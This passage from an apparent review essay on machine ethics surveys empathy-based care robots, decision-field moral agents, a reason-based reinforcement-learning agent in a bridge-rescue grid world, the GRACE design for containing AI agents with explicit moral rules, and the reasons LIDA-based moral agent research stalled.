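where *β* is how strongly the situation provokes empathy, *θ* is the robot's threshold, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much the situation calls for an empathic response. Suppose, with invented values, that someone is close to tears over the pills, so *β* is 0.9, while *θ* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.5. The robot's empathy is then 0.3. But the formula gives only an amount, and the article does not specify which theory that amount should favour.

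If more empathy makes a comforting lie more likely, the robot will be most inclined to praise badly sorted pills when the person is most upset, and the person may then take the wrong ones. A utilitarian who counted that risk would also object to the lie. Most hybrid designs use rules to check what feelings suggest, but this robot's feelings select its rules, so a misplaced feeling could also remove the rule against acting on it.

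The team planned to judge a robot's action by whether ethics experts would endorse it and by whether it matched what people typically do, and an action could meet one standard but fail the other. In 2019 the team had not yet run the experiments and was developing testbeds with Pepper, Nao and Milo robots. An earlier model of guilt had run in simulation, where it changed a robot's behaviour to make a repeated harm less likely, but the choice between theories had only been described.

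### Attention that moves between a goal and the rules

In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (2022), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues built a simulated agent that can pay attention to its goal or its rules, but not both at once. They first computed two complete strategies for crossing a grid. One reaches the destination as fast as possible, and the other also avoids forbidden squares, moves and colours. At each step, the agent deliberates briefly between the two using decision field theory, a psychological model in which preferences build up as attention shifts.

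Suppose the household robot can reach the neighbour's door across a flower bed, along a muddy path or round by the road. The first two columns below give invented values for each route. When the robot attends to its goal or to the rules, each route's score changes by its value on that criterion minus the average of the other two. The last column adds up the changes from one moment of attention to the goal and two to the rules.

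| Route | Value for the goal | Value for the rules | Change when attending to the goal | Change when attending to the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.40 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Path | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Road | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.45 |

The robot takes the road. It would have crossed the flower bed if it had attended to the goal for two moments and the rules for one. Chance determines which one it attends to at each moment, but a designer sets the probabilities. In the full model, older preferences also fade and similar options suppress each other, which can make a compromise such as the path the most frequent choice. People often choose compromises, but a weighted average of the two value columns would never rank the path first.

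Loreggia and colleagues compared this agent with one that used such an average in 100 randomly generated worlds. The decision-field agent took shorter routes and broke fewer constraints. The researchers then asked 185 people to each choose a road at nine squares of an 81-square grid, which gave about 21 answers per square. The decision-field agent's routes were closer to the human ones than the averaging agent's at every setting, and closest when attention went to the goal with probability 0.2 and to the constraints with probability 0.8.

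The human data are less direct than this suggests. The researchers assembled each route square by square from different people's answers, so no participant travelled a whole one. Each road also carried two scores, for speed and safety, which came from the agent's own two strategies. The participants therefore started with the agent's view of the problem, and a preference for a safe road may reflect prudence rather than morality. The comparison is decent evidence of how people trade off two visible scores, but it provides little evidence of how they recognise or weigh a moral rule.

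Several members of the team have also written about fast and slow thinking in AI, but the two strategies here don't differ in that way. Both are ready before the agent sets out, and the agent deliberates briefly before every step, even when the strategies agree. The model therefore doesn't address when an agent should switch from fast to slow thinking.

### A duty to rescue and a duty not to push

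In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that learns how to act from rewards but reasons explicitly about what it ought to do. In a small grid world, the agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also knock people into the water by colliding with them on the bridge.

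The agent has three trained neural networks: one for delivering parcels, one for rescuing people, and one for predicting which step would push somebody off the bridge. A separate reasoning unit determines which of them controls the next step. It uses default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them, in a logic that Dargasz adapts from the philosopher John Horty. The agent can learn two:

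- *B* → *C*: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them;
- *D* → *R*: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

The duty to rescue switches control to the rescue network, whereas the duty not to push only blocks dangerous steps and leaves the delivery network to choose among the rest.

A rule binds the agent if the facts trigger it, no conclusion the agent has accepted contradicts it, and no higher-ranked rule that also applies defeats it. The agent looks for a set of rules that, once accepted, contains every rule that binds the agent and no others.

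1. The agent stands next to a person on the bridge, and somebody else is drowning beyond them. Both *B* and *D* are true.
2. The agent works out which next steps would comply with each duty. The rescue network selects "down", so "down" is the only step that counts as rescuing. It is also the one step that would push the person off the bridge. No step satisfies both duties, so the agent adds "not both *C* and *R*" to its facts.
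3. It has not yet learned a ranking, so either rule passes the test by itself. The agent picks one at random, say *B* → *C*.
4. It rules out "down", and the delivery network picks "left" from the steps that remain. The agent carries on with the parcel.
5. A "moral judge" objects that the agent should have rescued someone, because a person was in the water. The agent already knows the rule *D* → *R*, so it only has to rank it above *B* → *C*.
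6. The next time this happens, *D* → *R* defeats the other rule. The rescue network takes over, and the agent steps down and pushes the person off the bridge.

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. That method adds moral rewards to the reward for delivering the parcel and weights them heavily enough that the best strategy always puts morality first. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs. In the last two rows, every run began with the conflict on the bridge, a collision pushed the person into the water only half the time, and anyone in the water had a chance of drowning at each step.

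| Agent and world | People pushed | Rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, original world | 44 | 631 in the 631 runs that needed one |
| Reward-trained, original world | 0 | 874 in the 874 runs that needed one |
| Reason-based, 10% chance of drowning per step | 456 | 761 in 1,000 |
| Reason-based, 30% chance of drowning per step | 450 | 413 in 1,000 |

In the original world, the reason-based agent detected 44 conflicts and pushed someone in 44 runs, as its ranking required. This is good evidence that its behaviour follows its reasoning.

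The reward-trained agent waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time, so the pushes were probably unnecessary. The reason-based agent could not choose to wait, because only the rescue network's preferred step counts as rescuing, and even a short wait followed by a rescue counts as a failure to rescue. The dilemma was therefore partly a result of how the agent defines a conflict, and not only of the situation in the simulated world. An agent that compared whole plans might have found the two duties compatible.

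The reward-trained agent made more rescues because it had learned where a person would fall and went there to wait, while the other agent often delivered its parcel before anybody fell. This difference is less significant because both agents saved everyone who needed it. Dargasz calculated that the weight on the moral rewards had to be 3.56 to guarantee the best moral behaviour from every starting point, but the training used 3.45, so the perfect record was not guaranteed.

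In the worlds with chance, always rescuing first is harder to defend. If the person on the bridge is about to move, waiting one step adds roughly a 10% risk that the other person drowns, while going ahead carries a 50% risk of putting somebody else in the river. Dargasz replies that the judge doesn't have these probabilities, and that rescuing first is sound reasoning without them. That is plausible for a first encounter, but much less so after hundreds of runs.

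Dargasz also argues that the agent has "moral robustness", meaning that its behaviour changes in proportion to morally significant changes in its circumstances. Unlike the reason-based agent, a reward-trained agent might switch from waiting to rushing when the risk of drowning rose from 10% to 11%, a difference that hardly matters. However, the reason-based agent also kept the same priority when the risk tripled, even though a significant change should have some effect by Dargasz's definition. Dargasz acknowledges that the agent's indifference to likely consequences can be seen as a serious limitation.

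### Learning from a moral judge

The judge in these experiments was a program that already contained the two rules and their ranking. The agent learned both rules and the ranking from 100 episodes of feedback, so the learning procedure works when the feedback is consistent and there are only two ranked rules to learn.

Even so, the judge and the agent interpreted the same duties differently. The judge required the agent to stay off the bridge whenever somebody was on it. The agent had learned from its rewards only to avoid collisions, and it walked onto the bridge behind people. The judge also required it to save whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person, who might be someone it had just pushed. The judge kept objecting, but the agent ignored the objections because its rules were already correct.

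A group of people could also act as the judge, and they might disagree. The published procedure adds a ranking after each correction but never withdraws an old one. If one person taught the agent to put rescue first and another taught it the reverse, each rule would rank above the other. Taken literally, Dargasz's definitions would let each rule defeat the other, and the only acceptable set of rules would be empty. The agent would have no duties and would go on delivering its parcel. A designer could prevent this by making the agent report the contradiction, but a person would still have to resolve it.

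### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, including Dargasz, turn this approach into a general design for containing AI agents in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). They argue that most current agents mix moral requirements and practical goals in a single learned strategy. People affected by such an agent can't find out which consideration decided a case or correct it separately, and engineers have to check the entire strategy at once.

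GRACE has three parts. A moral module uses default rules to determine which kinds of action, such as "report a risk of harm", are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, proposes a specific action that serves the agent's goal. A guard then blocks the action unless it is of a permitted kind. An outside moral advisor, which might be an expert committee, corrects the rules case by case and gives a reason each time. The moral module must use explicit logic, but the original agent can be almost anything, including a language model.

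Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so only the privacy rule applies, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a new rule and ranks it above privacy.

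The patient later sends a similar message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about his wishes, and nobody has ranked them. The moral module permits both options and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which may consider how likely he is to carry out the plan and whether an intervention would succeed. If the assistant decides to call for help, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

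The guard's check is useful because it concerns one clear fact. But the most serious question in the example is decided by the part of the system that GRACE was supposed to contain. That part may be a neural network whose reasons nobody can inspect, and it is allowed to consider its own goal. Choosing at random, as Dargasz's agent does, would be little better. The moral module could instead refer unranked conflicts to the advisor, though a patient in danger might not be able to wait.

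The example has another gap. The duty to report harm overrides the duty to protect the patient's location, which removes privacy from the list of permitted actions. If the assistant then respects his wish and reports nothing, there is no longer a reason to override the privacy rule. But the list doesn't restore privacy, so it wouldn't prevent the assistant from disclosing his location for some other purpose.

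The therapy assistant exists only as a description. Two proof-of-concept programs exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but Jahn and colleagues were still developing the full software in 2026. They planned to measure how much the moral checks reduce performance, how reliably agents follow them in new situations, and how well the system learns from real human overseers. Until then, most of the evidence about how the approach behaves comes from the bridge world.

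### Where the separation breaks down

Dargasz's retraining tests are relevant to the dispute over integration because they show which parts of an agent can be replaced independently. In one test, people fell into the water from a different spot. The reason-based agent kept heading for the old spot and made only 99 rescues in the 396 runs that needed one. A new rescue network fixed this without changes to the rules or the other two networks. The reward-trained agent made 61 rescues in 791 runs. Its moral rewards had to be reweighted and the whole agent retrained.

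In another test, the person who had been blocking the left bridge stood on the right one instead. The agent still had its rule against pushing people, but its collision-prediction network had no earlier examples of a person there. The agent pushed the person in 438 of 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. As with Briggs's soda cans, the failure came from wrong information rather than a flaw in the rule.

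Replacing the prediction network stopped the pushing, but the agent then delivered its parcel in only 586 runs. The delivery network kept choosing the right bridge, and when the moral check blocked that choice, the agent sometimes wandered into the river. The agent reached its destination every time only after the delivery network was trained with the new check in place.

These results favour a middle position. Keeping the rules in a separate, readable part made them easy to inspect and correct. But the part that pursues the goal had to learn alongside the moral check, so developers could not simply add the check to a finished agent. GRACE wraps existing agents of almost any design, and it may have the same problem if those agents have never learned to act under a moral check.

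The tests don't settle whether morality belongs in a general cognitive architecture, because the integrated agent was a single network trained on rewards, without LIDA's memories, feelings or deliberation. It avoided every push in the world it had trained in but failed badly in altered ones, which supports the complaint that such agents are brittle. Nobody has tested a LIDA agent in the bridge scenario, so it is unknown whether one would do better or worse.

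One advantage of small worlds is that researchers can repeat the same conflict a thousand times and know exactly which harms the agent could have avoided. On a hospital ward, it would be very hard to establish that the agent could have saved both people by waiting one more second.

These demonstrations are limited because their designers do much of the moral perception for the agents. The agent in the bridge world is told directly that a person is in the water, R781 receives its norms already labelled, and the travellers in the decision-field study see a safety score on every road. Beside a real river, either bridge-world agent would first have to tell a drowning person from a swimmer. Size is also a problem in the bridge world, where the main tests used a seven-by-seven grid. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, the reason-based agent still made 568 rescues in 577 runs,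 but the calculation of the rival's moral weight exceeded its two-hour limit.

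## Why the work stalled

The LIDA group published nothing on moral decisions after the 2015 CareBot chapter. The history of the wider effort to build moral agents on cognitive architectures is less clear, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### Did it stall?

Two surveys give a rough count. Of the 48 ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues classified in 2020, at least four rest on a cognitive architecture or a general model of the brain: two LIDA designs, a home robot running Soar, and the model by Cervantes and colleagues. Hajdas found nine implemented systems in 2025, including two of those four. Together, the surveys cover eleven such systems or designs from 2010 to 2024, five of which had appeared by 2016.

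By this count, interest never collapsed, though it was low throughout, with researchers producing fewer than one system a year. The true number is probably somewhat larger, since neither survey includes Iba and Langley's work on ICARUS. Hajdas also worked alone for ten weeks and excluded programs that used neural networks, a serious omission because so much of AI turned to them in this period.

The later systems did not build on the earlier ones, though. No two of the nine in Hajdas's review used the same architecture, and most could do very little. A robot running the DIARC architecture enforced social distancing by photographing the people in a room, and refused to take pictures in a bathroom. In a simulation using ARCADIA, an architecture designed around attention and intentional action, the agent's only moral choice was whether to keep carrying a green key or pick up a forbidden yellow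 one. Hajdas concluded that many of the agents were no better than existing programs that did similar jobs without a cognitive architecture.

The hybrid approach did not become standard either. Slightly fewer than a quarter of the machines in the 2020 survey combined top-down and bottom-up methods. About a quarter combined more than one ethical theory, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found no evidence that such systems were becoming more common. This surprised them, given the many calls for hybrids.

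A more favourable reading is that the work moved elsewhere. Researchers certainly kept studying the same questions. Bretz and Sun used CLARION to explain human judgments, Maier and colleagues studied how people learn to rely on moral rules, and Dargasz gave a learning agent explicit moral reasons. But there is little sign that researchers who used cognitive architectures turned to psychology. Of the six systems since 2016, five are artificial agents and only Bretz and Sun's models people. Dargasz's agent and its successor, GRACE, also keep moral rules in a separate part, which abandons the idea that moral choices should run on the same machinery as all other choices.

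The LIDA programme stopped, while the broader project continued slowly without producing a series of systems that each improved on the last. Nobody in the LIDA group seems to have published a reason for stopping. Madl and Franklin reported that parts of the architecture were missing and that consequences were hard to compute, and the builders of other systems reported hand-coded knowledge and poor testing. They presented these problems as limits of their own programs. The claim that these limits caused the halt is a later inference, as are the explanations based on the size of the groups and the rise of language models.

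### An unfinished architecture

The moral part of LIDA depended on general parts that did not yet run. A stored rule has no effect until the agent can deliberate, and LIDA still could not deliberate in 2015. Hajdas also reports that Madl and Franklin chose simple constraints because hybrids of top-down and bottom-up methods were too difficult to implement. The collaboration with Wallach and Allen had aimed to build such a hybrid, so by 2015 LIDA's developers had set that aim aside, at least temporarily.

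This is the best-documented explanation for LIDA, because it comes from the people writing the software. It does not explain why they didn't build a smaller version. IDA had already run a debate between proposers and objectors, and a few rules about copying software might have been enough to try the Photoshop example.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the moral agents researchers built on Soar and ACT-R were just as limited, even though both architectures are older than LIDA and have strong support communities. The Soar robot responded to requests for food by choosing the option with the highest utility score, and its developers counted a run as successful if it did so. The ACT-R agent, a storytelling robot that tried to persuade people to wear masks, stopped insisting when a user mentioned an allergy, but it could only choose among lines its designers had written in advance.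 If an unfinished architecture had been the main obstacle everywhere, these two systems should have got further.

### Knowledge entered by hand

A general architecture still needs knowledge of the world, which people usually had to enter by hand. Only 27% of the machines in the 2020 survey processed their input automatically. For most of the others, a person had to prepare each case first, as Dehghani and colleagues did when they encoded dilemmas for MoralDM. The ARCADIA agent's developers acknowledged that they had specified which actions conflicted because their program could not work this out.

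This burden is especially heavy for moral decisions. A program that schedules deliveries can ignore most facts about human life, but a household robot deciding even whether to borrow a wrench faces the frame problem of working out which of those facts are relevant.

LIDA's designers planned to address this by having the agent learn most of its knowledge from experience. But they had not implemented most forms of learning, so for LIDA this problem was largely a result of the unfinished architecture.

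Another answer is to limit the agent to one job, as Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend. This worked for IDA, whose designers could list most of what mattered in a posting. A narrow agent can manage with hand-entered knowledge, but it also has less need of a general architecture, so a team that took this advice would have had good reason to write a purpose-built program instead.

### Too many possible plans

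An agent that judges actions by their results has to predict those results, and the number of plans to consider grows very quickly. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, worked out how quickly using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

Suppose water is pouring from the pipe and the household robot can do four things: shut off the supply, fetch the neighbour's wrench, warn the people downstairs, and phone its owner. It can take any number of these actions, each at most once. The table shows how many plans are possible.

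| Actions in the plan | Plans if order makes no difference | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 15 | 64 |

The order of the actions matters, because more water leaks into the flat below if the robot phones its owner before shutting off the water. The robot also can't score the four actions separately and add up the scores, because fetching the wrench is useful if the robot then repairs the pipe, but pointless if the owner has already sent a plumber.

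With *n* actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans if order doesn't matter. If order matters, the number grows roughly as fast as *n* factorial, the product of all the whole numbers up to *n*. Ten actions give 1,023 plans when order is ignored and 9,864,100 when it counts. A robot that evaluated a thousand plans a second would need about two and three-quarter hours to evaluate all the ordered plans.

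Even this estimate is generous, because Stenseke's calculation assumes that the agent can look up exactly how good each plan would be, that it never repeats an action, and that nothing changes while it thinks. Stenseke found similar difficulties in applying rules and in learning, and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible.

An imperfect machine could still be useful. As Stenseke points out, a computer can easily handle four actions, and many problems that are too large to solve exactly have good approximate solutions. An agent can also rely on rules of thumb and past experience, as people do. But someone must decide how far an approximate solution may fall short of the best outcome. If the best plan saves everyone in the building and a quicker method finds one that saves half of them, the method's speed may not justify the worse result.

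The argument is strong against a robot that tries to calculate the best possible outcome, but much weaker against LIDA, which was meant to revise one proposal at a time rather than compare every plan. Madl and Franklin had also proposed limits on any calculation that involved many people. The number of possible plans grows in the same way when a robot plans deliveries, and that did not stop research on planning. The amount of computation required helps explain why Madl and Franklin kept CareBot simple, but it is a weak explanation for abandoning the moral work altogether.

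### No shared test

Researchers in machine ethics had no common way to tell whether one system was better than another. More than half of the papers in the 2020 survey contained no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about evenly between comparing a system's output with some standard and offering a formal proof. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement about what the correct output would be. Five years later, Hajdas still found no benchmarks.

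The surveys disagree even about how CareBot was evaluated. Tolmeijer and colleagues list it among the systems tested against the law, while Hajdas found no evaluation beyond the simulation. Tolmeijer and colleagues were probably referring to the legal test cases that Madl and Franklin only proposed.

Each obvious standard has a flaw. Ordinary people's opinions vary between cultures, and a majority can be badly wrong, as majorities once were about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on basic questions. The law is clearer but barely covers much of daily life. For example, lying is usually legal, but few people would want a care robot that routinely lied to them.

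Without a test, a team that added deliberation to a fast agent could not have shown that the agent's choices had improved. Other teams would have had no strong reason to adopt the architecture, which fits Hajdas's finding that nobody reused one. This may be the most plausible explanation for the field's lack of progress, because it applies equally to finished and unfinished architectures.

But the lack of a shared benchmark may also be a result of the stalled work. A benchmark is worth building only if several groups have systems that can take it, and an agent that picks up keys can't take the same test as one that persuades people to wear masks. A measure is also not enough by itself. MoralDM's developers could count how many dilemmas it got right, but this did not take the program beyond short written cases.

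A test may have been possible. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that people mostly agree about acceptable behaviour in ordinary situations, and that terrible dilemmas are rare. Despite disagreement among philosophers, a group could have collected a few hundred everyday cases from nurses and care workers, kept half of them back, and run several systems on the rest.

### How other researchers received LIDA

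LIDA was recognized as a model of the mind. In *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, a collection of memories by colleagues, Graesser, Kugele and Strain mention that John Anderson and John Laird, the creators of ACT-R and Soar, respected it. But few people used it to build moral agents. Both LIDA entries in the 2020 survey came from Franklin and his collaborators, and neither survey includes a moral agent built on LIDA by an unconnected group.

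One complaint was that LIDA did not specify its moral content. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) reports that critics have faulted hybrids such as the 2010 design for "normative ambiguity". In the critics' view, these hybrids combine the rigidity of rules with the obscurity of learned systems and offer no coherent moral framework. Tolmeijer and colleagues also could not assign either LIDA design to an ethical theory and labelled both ambiguous, though they did not mean this as a criticism.

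Wallach and colleagues presented LIDA as a platform and expected its values to come from training and stored rules. The complaint would be fair if they had meant LIDA to be a finished moral agent. In practice, though, nobody went on to supply the values. A team that adopted LIDA for moral work would have had to complete the software and decide what the agent should value.

Some critics doubted that anyone should build such agents. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) discusses the objections Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins published in 2019. They argued that a machine can play an important part in a morally serious setting without making moral judgments. A heart monitor, for example, should report its readings to the doctors, who should make the decisions. In their view, making machines safe can prevent most of the harm that worries people.

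Stenseke gives a rare first-hand account of how such questions can slow a builder down. Stenseke set out in 2020 to make moral robots but had not made one four years later, because building a robot required a theory of what it should do, and the search for that theory led back to philosophical debates Stenseke had hoped to escape. The resulting thesis recommends working on why to build moral machines alongside how to build them, since critics otherwise end up attacking imaginary machines.

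One researcher's experience cannot explain why a whole field stalled, and Stenseke was not working on LIDA. The objections by van Wynsberghe and Robbins appeared four years after the CareBot chapter. Doubts about the goal may have kept newcomers from building moral agents, but there is no evidence that these doubts influenced Franklin's group.

### What happened to Franklin's group

Much of the work depended on a few people, so a retirement or a change of interest could have ended it. Franklin retired in December 2013, according to *Stan Franklin*, a newsletter profile from the University of Memphis. He supervised 25 doctoral students to completion, two of them after he retired, and was working with two more when the profile appeared. Steve Strain, a member of the group, recalls in the collection by Graesser and colleagues that its weekly meetings became less frequent after the retirement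 and ended in early 2019. Strain and Franklin kept meeting weekly until September 2022, when Franklin became too ill. Franklin died in January 2023.

These dates fit a gradual decline but do not closely match the end of the moral work. The CareBot chapter came out more than a year after Franklin retired, and the group remained active long after it. Graesser remembers that Franklin was excited in 2018 to have published four articles with students that year. The Cognitive Computing Research Group's website lists a March 2021 talk by Sean Kugele, another member, on LIDA and its uses in robotics. The group still had people to write about LIDA, but they wrote about parts of it other than the moral work.

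Its small size may explain why nobody else took over. Cognitive architectures are hard to learn, and Hajdas suggests that this limits how much knowledge passes from one project to the next. A newcomer might need years to become productive with LIDA, and most of those who already knew it had worked with Franklin. Tolmeijer and colleagues also saw signs that machine ethics had split into clusters of researchers who confirmed one another's assumptions and rarely talked to other clusters. They did not think money was the barrier, because anyone with a computer could contribute.

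This explains LIDA's fragility better than it explains the field's slow progress. The nine systems in Hajdas's review came from different teams, which are unlikely to have all lost a leader or run out of students. Several teams may simply have finished their planned projects, since each had started with a particular moral behaviour and then picked an architecture to suit it.

### General competence by another route

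Language models are a good explanation of why nobody has resumed the LIDA group's work. A cognitive architecture promised one system that could take on many tasks, and language models now provide that without a detailed theory of the human mind. They cannot have caused the group to stop in 2015, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate course textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that prepares the model's instructions, runs tools, tracks the task and takes the model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing. Those rounds resemble LIDA's cognitive cycle. The harness also does some of the coordinating that LIDA's designers assigned to the workspace and the broadcast, but its developers do not have to show that people think the same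 way.

The clearest missing part that these models supply is language understanding. IDA could only match sailors' emails to fixed types, while a current language model can interpret a request and the reason for it. It also has broad knowledge that nobody had to enter by hand for the task. It can recognise that driving forward would knock over Briggs's tower of soda cans, that copying Photoshop may break the terms of its licence, and that a diabetic whose blood sugar is too low needs sugar quickly.

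LIDA also lacked a working theory of mind. Language models can often infer what somebody believes, wants or has misunderstood. If the diabetic patient asked for his usual dessert and said he had never had trouble with sugar, a model could infer that he had forgotten his condition and ask him about it before calling a nurse. But giving the right answer about a patient's beliefs is a different ability from remembering them while carrying a tray and listening for another patient's call. Van Duijn and colleagues treat theory of mind as something to test by experiment, and they discuss moral judgment separately from the step from judgment to moral behaviour.

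A language model can also write out reasons for and against an action. Its harness could keep track of unanswered objections so that they would not fade, as they could in LIDA. A developer could try this on the Photoshop case without first building perceptual memory, codelets or a model of attention.

A language model can describe the patient's autonomy and his health very well, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each should carry, or how the model should learn those weights. A model that writes a good objection may also fail to act on it. Language models have removed much of the effort that earlier systems needed to supply knowledge and understand language, but they have not settled the moral choices that LIDA's designers left open.

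The speed of change in AI may also have discouraged work on older designs. Stenseke noted that the number of AI publications rose from about 88,000 in 2010 to more than 240,000 in 2022, and worried that parts of the thesis would be out of date before it was printed. A doctoral student spending four years completing LIDA's deliberation would face the same risk and have fewer colleagues to read the result.

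### Language models inside cognitive architectures

Some researchers have proposed combining language models with cognitive architectures. *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) sets out three ways to do this and reports preliminary evidence for them. One draws on LIDA and Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple agents. In it, many small agents work together, some driven by language models and others by explicit symbols. *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (Joshi and Ustun) discusses a similar combination using Soar and another architecture, Sigma. Both papers propose designs for AI in general, not for making moral decisions in particular.

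LIDA has also had some influence on this newer work. In the collection by Graesser and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a language model with a global workspace as "recognizably a descendant" of Franklin's architecture. But he was writing about consciousness, and a workspace alone would not give such a model any particular values.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a tested moral agent that runs a language model inside an established cognitive architecture. GRACE is similar in that it surrounds a language model with explicit moral rules, but it is designed to contain an agent rather than to serve as a general model of the mind.

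Yaacov's 2025 proposal is closer to the original aim of combining slow moral reasoning with fast reactions. Its slow system would gather arguments from several ethical theories and discard any that fall below a universal moral threshold. It would learn this threshold from moral theories and from cases where following a principle led to a plainly indefensible result. A second layer would add the priorities of a particular culture or institution, as long as they stayed above the threshold. The system would then map who and what a decision affects, look for possible solutions, and weigh the remaining arguments.

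Yaacov's example is a care-home resident, Mr. Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off essential treatment, which puts him and others in danger. Concern for consequences favours sedating him, respect for his autonomy counts against force, and a caring person would want to keep his trust. Yaacov thinks a good answer has to draw on all three, so the robot should use only enough sedation to relieve Mr. Johnson's distress, guide him gently without restraining him, and reassure him throughout. A system that picked a single theory for each decision would be unlikely to find this combination.

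Mr. Johnson may hurt someone before a long deliberation ends, so the slow system would also train faster models to respond well in real time without repeating all of its reasoning. LIDA's designers similarly planned for rules that often came up in deliberation to eventually become habits.

The fast model is also the most vulnerable part of the proposal. Yaacov criticises systems that apply weights they learned in advance, because careful thought can change one's understanding of what is at stake. A model trained for quick responses would have the same weakness. Suppose Mr. Johnson is resisting because a nurse has brought him another patient's medicine. The slow system might discover this by asking why he was upset. The fast model, trained on many cases of confused residents refusing treatment they needed, might calm him down and help him take the wrong pills. Yaacov's design exists only on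 paper, so nobody has been able to measure how often its fast model would make such a mistake, or whether it would hand over to the slow system when it should.
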